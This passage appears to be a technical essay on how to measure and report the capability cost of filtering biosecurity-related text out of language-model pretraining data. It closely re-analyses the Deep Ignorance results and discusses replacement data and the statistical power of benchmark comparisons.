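# Reporting the capability cost of safety-motivated pretraining data filtering as a Pareto frontier

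## What a pretraining filter removes and what a benchmark measures

Pretraining data filtering removes text about a dangerous subject from a language model's corpus before training begins. A model that isn't trained on this text should not learn the subject, so a user who removes the model's other safeguards should find little to misuse. But the removed text may also contain harmless, useful knowledge, which the model would lose too. Researchers comparing two filters therefore have to measure both the gain in safety and the loss of capability, then find a way to report them together.

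### How a filter works

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a large language model. The developer gathers a corpus of text, mostly from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability next time. Training drives down a quantity called the loss:

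loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction.

A model learns facts because they help it predict text. For example, a model trained on many virology papers is better at predicting the text of a new one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. This explains the interest in filtering the pretraining corpus.

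A pretraining data filter scores each piece of text for its resemblance to the target domain, which is the knowledge the developer wants to keep out of the model, and removes text that passes a threshold. The crudest scorer is a keyword list. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with and without a biosecurity filter, used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive biology. The final blocklist had 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged every document that contained at least two. A classifier is a subtler scorer, a small model that learns from labelled examples and gives each text a number between 0 and 1. *Deep Ignorance* ran its classifier only on documents the blocklist had flagged, which kept the compute used for filtering below 1% of the compute used for training.

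The share of documents removed depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. In the corpus for the last stage of training, which was rich in scientific text, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier as a second check reduced this to 4.96% at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

A hypothetical veterinary college web page on avian influenza has two paragraphs. The first summarises research on the mutations that let the virus spread through the air between mammals. The second tells poultry farmers how to recognise a sick flock, disinfect a shed and report an outbreak. A biosecurity filter is meant to catch the first paragraph but not the second, which is ordinary animal-health advice. If the filter works on whole documents, it keeps both or removes both. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* splits a long document into chunks and flags the whole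 document if any chunk exceeds the threshold, so one bad passage can cause a mostly harmless document to be removed. A filter that works on smaller passages could remove only the first paragraph, but it would have less context for judging each passage.

### Missed hazards and wrongly removed text

A filter can miss hazardous text, which then reaches the model, or it can remove benign text. Two ratios describe these errors. Precision is the share of the removed documents that really were hazardous. Recall is the share of all the hazardous documents that the filter removed. Suppose that a corpus holds 10,000 documents, 100 of them hazardous, and that a developer tries one classifier at two thresholds:

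| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 80 | 245 |
| Hazardous documents removed | 72 | 98 |
| Benign documents removed | 8 | 147 |
| Precision | 90% | 40% |
| Recall | 72% | 98% |

Lowering the threshold removes 26 more hazardous documents and 139 more benign ones, bringing the benign total to 147, about 1.5% of the 9,900 in the corpus. These are the benign documents that most resemble the target, so they come largely from the adjacent domain, the harmless knowledge closest to the target. For a biosecurity filter, that might be immunology, vaccine research or advice to poultry farmers. If the corpus held only 300 benign documents on infectious disease and nearly all of the 147 came from there, the model would lose about half of its material in that field. Its general capability, meaning its ability on tasks largely unrelated to the target domain, such as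 law or everyday reasoning, might hardly change.

Real filters can be much less precise than the table suggests. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its terms included "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", which also occur in plenty of harmless text. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than on the open web, and precision tends to fall as hazards get rarer. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the main training corpus, or about 35 million of its 410 million documents. The classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, confirmed only 0.94% of the corpus as hazardous. If the classifier were always right, about one flagged document in nine would be hazardous. The real share is probably somewhat higher, since a classifier at that threshold misses some hazards,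 but the blocklist alone still seems to have removed mostly benign text. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they preferred removing too much to letting hazards through.

Precision and recall describe the filter, but a developer wants to know how filtering affects the model. A model may learn the same fact from a hundred other documents, or it may have depended on the few that the filter removed. To find out, the developer has to train a model on the remaining data and test it, which is slow and expensive. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

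### Benchmarks with a fixed recipe

If two teams filter their training text differently and one also trains a larger model for longer, nobody can tell how much of the difference in performance comes from the filters. A fixed-recipe benchmark avoids this problem by letting entrants choose only the training data. The organisers set the model's architecture, the training code and the amount of compute, so differences in the results come from the data, apart from some random variation between runs.

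The best-known example for language models is *DataComp-LM* (2024), which provides a common pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, a set of training recipes and 53 test tasks. An entrant picks one of five scales. At the smallest, the entrant trains a model of 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens, and at the largest, a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens. According to the project page, the smallest scale takes about 26 H100 GPU-hours and the largest about 7,300. The entrant then either filters the common pool or, in a separate track, brings other data.

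The benchmark condenses the results by averaging. Raw accuracies do not average well, because a model that guesses gets 50% on a task with two options and 25% on a task with four. DataComp-LM therefore rescales each task first:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On the rescaled measure, random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, so an accuracy of 62.5% on a four-option task becomes 0.5. The CORE score is the mean over 22 selected tasks, and the EXTENDED score is the mean over all 53. Among 7-billion-parameter models trained on 280 billion tokens, the model trained on the project's own dataset had a CORE score of 48.9, compared with 41.9 for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a rival dataset.

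Researchers still use the DataComp-LM framework, although its dataset is no longer the strongest. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) ran all the experiments in *Hubs or Fringes* on the official DataComp-LM pipeline, with a revised CORE suite of 23 tasks. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) lists DataComp-LM among the established data benchmarks but says they concentrate on traditional methods such as heuristic filtering and deduplication. In *FLUX* (2026), 3-billion-parameter models trained on a newer dataset averaged 51.92 across nine tests, compared with 50.48 for those trained on the DataComp-LM dataset.

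DataComp-LM also produced a widely used quality filter. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes it as a light classifier that learns to tell clear, question-and-answer-style text from random web pages, so that the developer can keep the top-scoring documents. A safety filter works the same way, except that the developer removes the top-scoring documents. O'Brien and colleagues took most of their training text from the DataComp-LM dataset, so their "unfiltered" model is unfiltered only with respect to biosecurity.

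*Deep Ignorance* also followed the fixed-recipe principle, using the same model size and training settings for its filtered and unfiltered models. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, explains in its blog post that this is why it attributes the differences between the models to the filter.

### Tests for hazardous and for benign knowledge

DataComp-LM ranks datasets by how capable they make a model. A benchmark for safety filters also needs a second quantity that should go down. For biology, the usual choice is WMDP-Bio, the biosecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry.

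Publishing a test of how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so Li and colleagues wrote proxy questions about knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous kind. In how hazardous they are, the questions fall between textbook biology and instructions for making a pathogen. A model's result on such a test is its hazard score, and lower is safer. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not prove a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to put the facts together. To check the proxy, they also tested two models on 122 questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after a procedure that suppressed their hazardous knowledge. This is decent support for the proxy, though it rests on two models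 and one procedure.

The most common test of benign knowledge is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which covers 57 subjects from law and philosophy to physics, again with four options per question. O'Brien and colleagues measure general capability with 53 of these subjects, leaving out the four closest to what the filter removes. They measure benign knowledge in the adjacent domain with two of those four, high-school and college biology. They exclude the other two, virology and medical genetics, from both subsets because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The study adds three tests of common sense and reading comprehension (PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA).

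The format of a test also affects its result. A multiple-choice test shows the model every option, so the model can sometimes pick the right one without knowing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP-Bio right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then gave three language models the options without the questions, and each got at least half of them right. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, nearly a third of the total. The researchers removed those questions and kept the remaining 868 as a "robust" subset.

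In cloze evaluation, the model gets the question without the list of options, and the tester computes the probability that the model assigns to the text of each possible answer. This probability is calculated as it is for the loss and averaged over the answer's tokens, so that long answers are not penalized for their length. The answer with the highest average counts as the model's choice. The method does not suit questions with options such as "all of the above", so O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 such questions, leaving 1,076.

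Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 72% on all of WMDP-Bio, 65% on the robust subset and 46% on the cloze version. The subsets contain somewhat different questions, so the format does not account for the entire drop. Even so, a hazard score is hard to interpret unless the report names the version of the test.

### Two numbers that can pull apart

Each entry in a benchmark of safety filters yields at least two numbers, a hazard score and a capability result, and neither is enough on its own to rank the filters. A model that has learned nothing and guesses at every question could get the best hazard score, and a model trained on unfiltered data will often get the best capability result.

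An average over capability tests can also hide the most important loss. Li and colleagues used unlearning, which suppresses knowledge in a finished model, to lower one model's WMDP-Bio score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance. Its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model retained college biology but lost introductory virology, which barely affected the average because it is one of 57 subjects. Averages can hide such differences even when no safety measure is involved. In experiments by Badoni and colleagues, text from the best-connected websites improved symbolic reasoning, while text from obscure ones improved factual knowledge and common sense.

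A benchmark's organisers must decide how many capability results to show and how to compare them with the hazard score. They can print the numbers side by side, combine them into a single score, admit only models whose loss of capability stays under a limit, or plot the Pareto frontier, which is the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on another. The choice can change which filter appears best, even when the measurements stay the same.

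## What the Deep Ignorance models kept and lost

For Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models that differ only in how their data was filtered, tested each one for hazardous and benign knowledge, and released the models. Their abstract reports "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". The scores support this claim fairly well for one of the study's two main filters and less well for the other. They also provide little evidence about the biology closest to the hazard, where a filter is most likely to do damage.

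### Training the models

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, an older open model from EleutherAI. The researchers first pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of English web text from a deduplicated copy of the DataComp-LM dataset. They then trained it on another 50 billion tokens in an annealing stage, which resets the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and uses a richer mix of text. Half of this mix was new web text, 23% was academic papers, and 17% was Flan, a large collection of tasks and exam-style questions with answers. Nearly all the rest came from Wikipedia and StackExchange. The researchers included more science than a comparable open recipe does so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio and the filters would have something to remove.

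Deep Ignorance trained its unfiltered model just long enough to pass 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, then used the rest of its compute on filtered models. The unfiltered model scored 53%, compared with 67% for OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size with far more training. One run took about five days on 128 H100 GPUs, and the compute contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. Filtering shrinks the corpus, so the filtered runs repeated a little data to reach the same 550 billion tokens.

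### The filters and what they removed

Single-stage filtering uses the keyword blocklist alone. Multi-stage filtering adds the classifier, a small language model fine-tuned from ModernBERT-Large, at a threshold of 0.0105. Pretraining and annealing can each use either method, which gives four combinations.

The names of the two main filters are a little misleading, because the filters differ only in annealing. Both are single-stage in pretraining, where they removed the same 8.42% of documents, so the weak filter is exactly as strict as the strong one for ten-elevenths of the training tokens. In annealing, the strong filter is still single-stage and removed 9.36% of documents (about 8.3 million), while the weak filter is multi-stage and removed 4.96% (about 4.4 million), which the researchers replaced with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. In their online collection of released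 models, O'Brien and colleagues give the name "e2e-weak-filter" to a different model, with multi-stage filtering in both pretraining and annealing.

These are percentages of documents, not tokens, and the two can differ a lot. Web pages made up half of the annealing tokens but only 23% of the annealing documents.

Filtering took little computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that multi-stage filtering of both corpora required 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. The weak filter required 0.61%. About half of the larger total was used to generate synthetic examples for training the classifier, and that work need not grow with the corpus. The estimate leaves out the blocklist, which runs on ordinary processors, and any time the GPUs spent idle. The full filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours,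 about 18% of the GPU-hours in a training run. For a developer who pays for GPUs by the hour, filtering might therefore be a larger share of the training bill than 0.83%, although one filtered corpus can be used to train many models.

The researchers also published a few random examples of documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing mix. The classifier had confirmed all of them as hazardous. The academic papers included a review of infectious agents in Crohn's disease and a study of small RNA molecules in patients with hepatitis B. The web pages were a summary of research on lung-transplant rejection and a news item about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19. The filter also removed Wikipedia articles on combination antibiotics and on the 2020 Conference USA men's basketball tournament, which the pandemic cut short. One of the StackExchange examples was a programmer's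 question about protecting .NET code from reverse engineering.

The low threshold helps to explain such mistakes, since the filter removes a document even if the classifier scores it only slightly above 1%. Some of the classifier's training labels also favour removal, because they came from a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers had told to label borderline text as hazardous and to favour that label for technical text about COVID. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have a high false-positive rate, but they did not measure it on the training corpora.

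Losing a basketball article hardly matters, but losing medical papers matters more, because they belong to the adjacent domain and academic papers made up most of what the filters removed from the annealing mix. If the models did lose useful knowledge through filtering, medicine and immunology are the first places to look for it.

### Results for the five models

O'Brien and colleagues give the results for the unfiltered model and all four combinations of pretraining and annealing filters in an appendix. Each row below names the pretraining filter and then the annealing filter. The first two columns of scores are versions of WMDP-Bio, where lower is safer. The next four are benign tests, where higher is better, and the last column is their mean. All scores are percentages.

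| Pretraining / annealing | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Benign mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 |
| Single / single (strong filter) | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 |
| Single / multi (weak filter) | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 |
| Multi / single | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 |
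| Multi / multi | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 |

Every filter lowered both hazard scores. The strong filter lowered the cloze score the most, to about the level of random guessing, and the weak filter lowered the multiple-choice score the most.

Three of the four filtered models have a higher benign mean than the unfiltered model. The mean is 1.83 points higher with the weak filter, and it is lower only with the strong filter, by 0.52 points. A developer who saw only these means might conclude that filtering doesn't reduce capability, or even that it improves it.

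### The seven-point gain on LAMBADA

Most of the apparent improvement comes from one test. LAMBADA asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, chosen so that people can guess the word only if they have read the whole passage. The weak filter's model scored 54.05%, almost seven points above the unfiltered model. As one of four tests with equal weight, LAMBADA accounts for 1.74 of the 1.83 points by which the mean rose. Without it, the picture is much flatter:

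| Filter | Change in mean of four tests | Change without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Single / single (strong filter) | −0.52 | −0.76 |
| Single / multi (weak filter) | +1.83 | +0.12 |
| Multi / single | +0.17 | −0.36 |
| Multi / multi | +1.32 | +0.19 |

It is hard to see why removing virology papers would help a model finish a passage of fiction or dialogue. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the released baseline, also gives scores from before annealing. At that point the unfiltered model scored 63.03% on LAMBADA, and the model with single-stage filtering scored 60.82%. Scores then fell during annealing, by 16 points for the unfiltered model, 13.5 for the strong filter's model and only 7 for the weak filter's model. The weak filter's apparent benefit on LAMBADA therefore reflects a smaller loss during annealing, for reasons that are unclear.

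Another experiment in the study makes the gain look even more superficial. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents to check that the filtered model's low hazard score did not just reflect unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests. LAMBADA scores rose to 61.58% for the unfiltered model and 61.73% for the filtered one, leaving almost no gap. This fine-tuning used about 36 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the main training. A difference that nearly disappears after so little training probably has more to do with how the models respond to the test's format than with how well they understand text.

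In this experiment, the unfiltered model starts at 51.87% on LAMBADA rather than the 47.08% reported in the main results, and the study does not explain the difference. Measured against the higher figure, the weak filter's gain shrinks from seven points to about two.

### The loss on MMLU

MMLU is the most informative of the four benign tests because it is the only one that mainly tests knowledge of academic subjects. PIQA and HellaSwag test common sense about everyday situations, which a biosecurity filter should barely affect. All four filtered models scored lower on MMLU than the unfiltered one, by 1.71 points with the strong filter, 0.10 with the weak filter, 1.01 with multi/multi and 1.76 with multi/single.

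The models with single-stage filtering in annealing had the two largest losses. Annealing accounts for only an eleventh of the tokens, but the academic text is concentrated there, and single-stage filtering removed nearly twice as much of it, which may explain the losses.

The scores from before annealing, however, fit this explanation poorly. The unfiltered model scored 42.80% on MMLU, the model with single-stage filtering 43.46% and the model with multi-stage filtering 41.04%. Multi-stage filtering always removes less than single-stage filtering, because it can remove only documents that the blocklist has already flagged, yet its model scored 2.4 points lower. Lost text can't easily explain that gap, which suggests that differences of a point or two may be partly chance variation between training runs.

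The MMLU loss from the weak filter is uncertain too. In the main results, the model trained with the weak filter scored 0.10 points below the unfiltered model. In the fine-tuning experiment, it scored 0.96 points lower before any fine-tuning (44.74% against 45.70%) and 1.99 points lower after both models had trained on the same multiple-choice documents. None of these losses is large, but a reader who saw only the first would think that the weak filter had almost no effect on MMLU.

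Biology could account for the strong filter's entire 1.71-point MMLU loss only if the model lost nearly all its knowledge of the four subjects closest to what the filter removes. The MMLU column appears to cover all 57 subjects, including these four. If every subject has equal weight, the four would have to lose about 24 points each. By comparison, if virology and medical genetics both fell from 45% to the 25% expected from guessing, the overall score would drop by only 0.7 points. Unless the losses in all four were that large, at least part of the drop lies in other subjects or is noise.

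The claim of no observed degradation is therefore a fair summary of the weak filter's main results, but it overstates how well the strong filter did. O'Brien and colleagues are more exact elsewhere. The body of the paper reports "no apparent net degradation of non-bio capabilities", and "net" allows a gain on one test to cancel a loss on another. In the appendix they note that single-stage filtering lowers the benign mean by less than a point, and in EleutherAI's blog post they acknowledge "slight regressions in MMLU" under the strong filter. The abstract could have reported that the strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points and each of the other tests by less than one point. Those losses are still small relative to the fall in hazardous knowledge, and reporting them would have let readers judge the tradeoff for themselves.

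### High-school and college biology

The study measures the adjacent domain only by a separate score on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and no column in the table isolates it. Leaving out virology and medical genetics makes the score easier to interpret, since a wrong answer in virology might mean that the filter had worked as intended, but it also removes the two subjects in which harmless knowledge was most at risk.

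The paper presents the biology results as bars in a chart, without printed values. In the version that O'Brien and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the chart's axis is marked from 20% to 60%, so one percentage point is about a fortieth of the height. A reader could easily see a collapse in biology but would struggle to tell a one-point loss from a two-point loss. The researchers describe the effects across the benign tests as minor. EleutherAI's model card lists only the overall MMLU score, but the models are public, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run MMLU on them and report each subject separately.

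Even exact scores in school and college biology would not show how much the models lost, because those subjects differ from much of what the filter removed. A random sample of the blocklist includes "memory b cells", "interferon response", "hematopoiesis", "taq dna polymerase" and "in situ hybridisation", which come from immunology, the study of blood and routine laboratory work. The basic facts of cell biology or genetics appear in many documents, most of which use no more than one term on the list, so a model can still learn them from the remaining text. More specialised knowledge of the immune system is more likely to appear in papers that use several of these terms. Single-stage filtering removes all of those papers, so a model could learn much less immunology and still keep its score in college biology.

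The researchers wrote in the blog post that they were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the training data made so little difference, and that they came to think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. Their results suggest this is true for general capability, but two school-level subjects are too little evidence to conclude the same for the fields next to the hazard.

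### The extra-weak filter

The suite also contains a model that the paper's results leave out, trained on data from an extra-weak filter. This filter is the multi/multi filter with the classifier threshold raised to 0.5, so it removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents.

According to EleutherAI's model card, the model trained with the extra-weak filter scored 38.02% on the robust multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio and 29.37% on the cloze version. Its hazard score, the average of the two, fell by 5.96 points, compared with 9.76 for the strong filter. The extra-weak filter therefore achieved about 60% of the strong filter's reduction while removing about a ninth as many pretraining documents. This suggests that much of the hazardous knowledge is in a small share of the text, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a more precise filter.

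On the benign benchmarks, the model trained with the extra-weak filter scored 44.13% on MMLU, 77.04% on PIQA, 46.85% on LAMBADA and 55.29% on HellaSwag. Its MMLU score dropped by 0.79 points, less than half the drop with the strong filter but more than the 0.10-point drop with the weak filter, which removed far more text. If each removed document took away a little knowledge, the extra-weak filter should have caused the smallest drop. Either the replacement documents in the weak filter's annealing mix made up for much of what it removed, or the differences are too small to interpret.

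*Bergson* (2026), a later paper about a software library for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, also suggests that hazardous knowledge is concentrated in relatively few tokens. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the strong filter's model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the hazardous papers that accompany WMDP, and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's biosecurity score. They then repeated the training without the most influential 10% of tokens. The model's loss on the evaluation rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they left out a random 10%. A filter that could find such tokens might spare much of the surrounding text. However, the comparison measured only hazardous knowledge, so it does not show how much benign knowledge such a filter would preserve.

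### The cost of circuit breaking

A small loss on MMLU may be acceptable if the alternatives cause as large a loss. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied to finished models. It trains a small set of additional weights to scramble the model's internal activity on hazardous text and leave it unchanged on benign text. They also tried combining circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal activity to provoke hazardous answers and train the model to resist.

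Plain circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's scores by 1.31 points on MMLU and 5.25 on HellaSwag. The adversarial version lowered them by 2.19 and 0.83 points. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.71 points and did not lower the HellaSwag score. On benign tests, filtering is therefore at least competitive with the methods it might replace.

A developer can also combine filtering with circuit breaking, but the combined loss does not equal the sum of the separate losses. The strong filter and plain circuit breaking separately lowered MMLU scores by a total of 3.02 points, but the model that combined them lost 5.47. With the adversarial version of circuit breaking, the separate losses total 3.90 points, but the combined model lost only 2.84.

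One of the combined models, with both the weak filter and adversarial circuit breaking, has the highest benign mean of all the models in the suite that completed annealing, at 58.00%. It scored 1.40 points below the unfiltered model on MMLU and about the same on PIQA and HellaSwag, but almost nine points above it on LAMBADA. Ranking the models by this mean would therefore misleadingly suggest that adding both safeguards makes a model more capable.

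### Chatbots, research tasks and larger models

All the benign tests have fixed answers: the model picks from a list in MMLU, PIQA and HellaSwag, and supplies a single word in LAMBADA. The researchers did not test whether a filtered model could explain how a vaccine works, summarise a clinical trial or find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. The released models would be poorly suited to such tests because they have had no training in following instructions. EleutherAI warns that they often repeat themselves and that structured benchmarks suit them best.

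On WMDP-Bio, the strong filter lowered the score by 7.60 points in the multiple-choice format and by 11.90 points in the cloze format, where the model cannot compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge in both formats but benign biology only in multiple choice. If filtering affects benign biology knowledge in the same way, the MMLU biology scores understate how much of it the filters removed.

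In the August 2025 preprint, O'Brien and colleagues warned that removing so much data might affect the models in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks would miss. They dropped this warning from the limitations section of the conference version, but kept the caveat that they tested only text models of one size, without instruction training.

The models may also have had little specialised knowledge, such as immunology, to lose. The unfiltered model got 45% on MMLU, only 20 points above guessing, and was weaker than other open models of its size even in 2025. The same filter might reduce a stronger model's abilities more, because more of that model's knowledge would come from the specialised papers that the filter removes.

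## Matched comparisons and the smallest detectable cost

Each loss in the previous section is a difference between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. This difference is the filter's capability cost:

capability cost = matched baseline's result − filtered model's result

The capability cost of a filter is the matched baseline's score minus the filtered model's score. The matched baseline is an unfiltered model with the same architecture, training recipe and number of training tokens as the filtered model. On MMLU, for example, the model trained with O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter scored 1.71 points below its baseline. A negative cost means that the filtered model did better, as the model trained with their weak filter did on LAMBADA. For a loss, where lower is better, the cost is the filtered model's loss minus the baseline's.

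Filtering removes text from the corpus, so the filtered and unfiltered models can't match in every respect. The developer has to decide what to train the filtered model on in place of the removed text, and the measured capability cost depends partly on that decision.

### What the filtered model reads instead

Suppose a filter removes 10 billion tokens from a 100-billion-token corpus. The developer has at least four options, and each adds something to the measured capability cost besides the effect of the removal.

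| In place of the removed text, the model reads | What else affects the measured cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A tenth less training, which probably lowers every score |
| Some of the remaining text again | Repeated text, which usually teaches a model less than new text |
| New text from the same general source | Extra text on all subjects, with little from the adjacent domain |
| Harmless text from the adjacent domain | Extra training in the field most at risk |

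The published studies made up for the removed text in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some text in pretraining, making about 1.09 passes over what the blocklist left if the removed documents were of average length. They refilled the weak filter's annealing mix with documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, started from a larger pool of text so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples.

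Drawing replacement text from a larger pool avoids repetition, but it doesn't restore the lost coverage of the adjacent domain. If a filter removes mostly biology and the developer replaces it with average web text, the model still trains on less biology than the baseline did. Documents that a classifier has cleared are much closer to what the filter removed, so they can restore some of the harmless knowledge that was lost.

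It is hard to tell from the published results how much of the capability loss the replacement documents make up for. The weak filter of O'Brien and colleagues lowered MMLU scores less than the strong one, but it also removed less of the annealing mix, and related text replaced what it removed. None of the study's published comparisons changes only the replacement. Kyle O'Brien has since remarked informally that replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology recovered most of the lost benign knowledge, and that the choice of replacement matters more than it seems to. If so, the same filter without replacement would reduce capability considerably more than the weak filter's results suggest.

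### Whether a benchmark should allow replacement

The case for allowing replacement is that developers who filter a corpus for a real product can replace the removed data, and would do so anyway. A benchmark that forbids replacement would overstate how much filtering reduces capability in practice. It might also discourage developers from using a safeguard that they could have had with almost no loss of capability.

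On the other hand, replacement makes it harder to compare filters. An entrant with a crude filter and a fine collection of biology textbooks could beat an entrant with a precise filter and no textbooks. There is also a problem with the baseline. The extra biology might have helped the unfiltered model just as much, as in this invented example of four models and their scores on a biology test:

| | Ordinary text | Extra harmless biology |
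|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 50% | 53% |
| Filtered | 46% | 49% |

Without replacement, the filter lowers the score by 4 points. With replacement, the drop is still 4 points, because the filtered model with extra biology scores 49% and the unfiltered model with the same extra biology scores 53%. This is the fair comparison because a developer who had the extra biology could have trained the unfiltered model on it too. Comparing the filtered model with the ordinary baseline, which scores 50% without the extra biology, would make the drop appear to be only 1 point.

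A developer can use the 1-point figure to predict how the new model will compare with the old one, and a researcher can use the 4-point figure to see how much capability the filter removed. A benchmark should therefore report the cost with and without replacement, and publish the replacement text so that others can add it to the baseline. If the organisers can report only one figure, the cost without replacement is the better basis for ranking filters. The number of tokens should stay the same with or without replacement.

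The hazard score also needs reporting both ways, because adding more documents that a blocklist flagged but a classifier cleared could raise it along with the biology score. These documents lie close to the target domain, and some will be hazardous ones that the classifier missed.

DataComp-LM's separate track for entrants who bring other data is a precedent. Training four models at DataComp-LM's smallest size would take only about 104 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 for a single run by O'Brien and colleagues.

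### Sampling error on 454 biology questions

Chen and colleagues report that their chosen filter caused "no significant drop" on any test of harmless ability, which is a weaker claim than "no drop". A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. If this would happen more than 5% of the time, researchers usually call the difference not significant. A filter that does no damage will usually produce a difference that is not significant, but so will a damaging filter if the ability test is too small to detect the damage.

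The biology test in Deep Ignorance is a good example of a small test. MMLU has 310 questions on high-school biology and 144 on college biology, 454 in total. These are a sample of all the questions that the test's writers could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a model that answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

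standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

With p = 0.5 and N = 454, the standard error of one model's score is 2.3 points. If two models had answered separate sets of 454 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √2 times as large, or 3.3 points. A difference must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the filtered model would have to score 6.5 points below its baseline for the drop to be significant.

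Fortunately, both models answer the same questions. If a set of questions happens to be hard, it lowers both scores, and much of the bad luck cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes this as

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the two models' results on a question. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models tend to get the same questions right. In practice, only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong contribute to the error. When the two scores are close, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the number of such questions, divided by N.

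The table gives three cases for the 454 biology questions. The last column allows for the chance that noise hides a real cost. A test would detect a true cost of exactly 1.96 standard errors only about half the time. To be detected four times out of five, a cost has to be about 2.8 standard errors.

| Questions on which the models disagree | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant drop | True cost detected four times in five |
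|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unrelated answers) | 3.3 points | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| 114 (typical pair) | 2.4 points | 4.6 points | 6.6 points |
| 40 (very similar pair) | 1.4 points | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |

The middle row follows a rule of thumb from Wang, who compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. A filtered model and its baseline share a training recipe and most of their training text, so they may agree more often than a typical pair. Running the released models on the test would give the actual standard error.

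Until someone does, the biology results in Deep Ignorance rule out a collapse but not a loss of three or four points. Smaller losses are detectable on MMLU as a whole, which has 14,042 questions. By the same rule of thumb, its standard error is about 0.4 points, and the strong filter's loss of 1.71 points is about four times that. The choice of questions almost certainly doesn't explain that loss, though the choice of training run might.

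### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights and takes the documents in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so a different seed gives a slightly different model. Adding test questions can't remove this variation, because all the questions go to the same two models.

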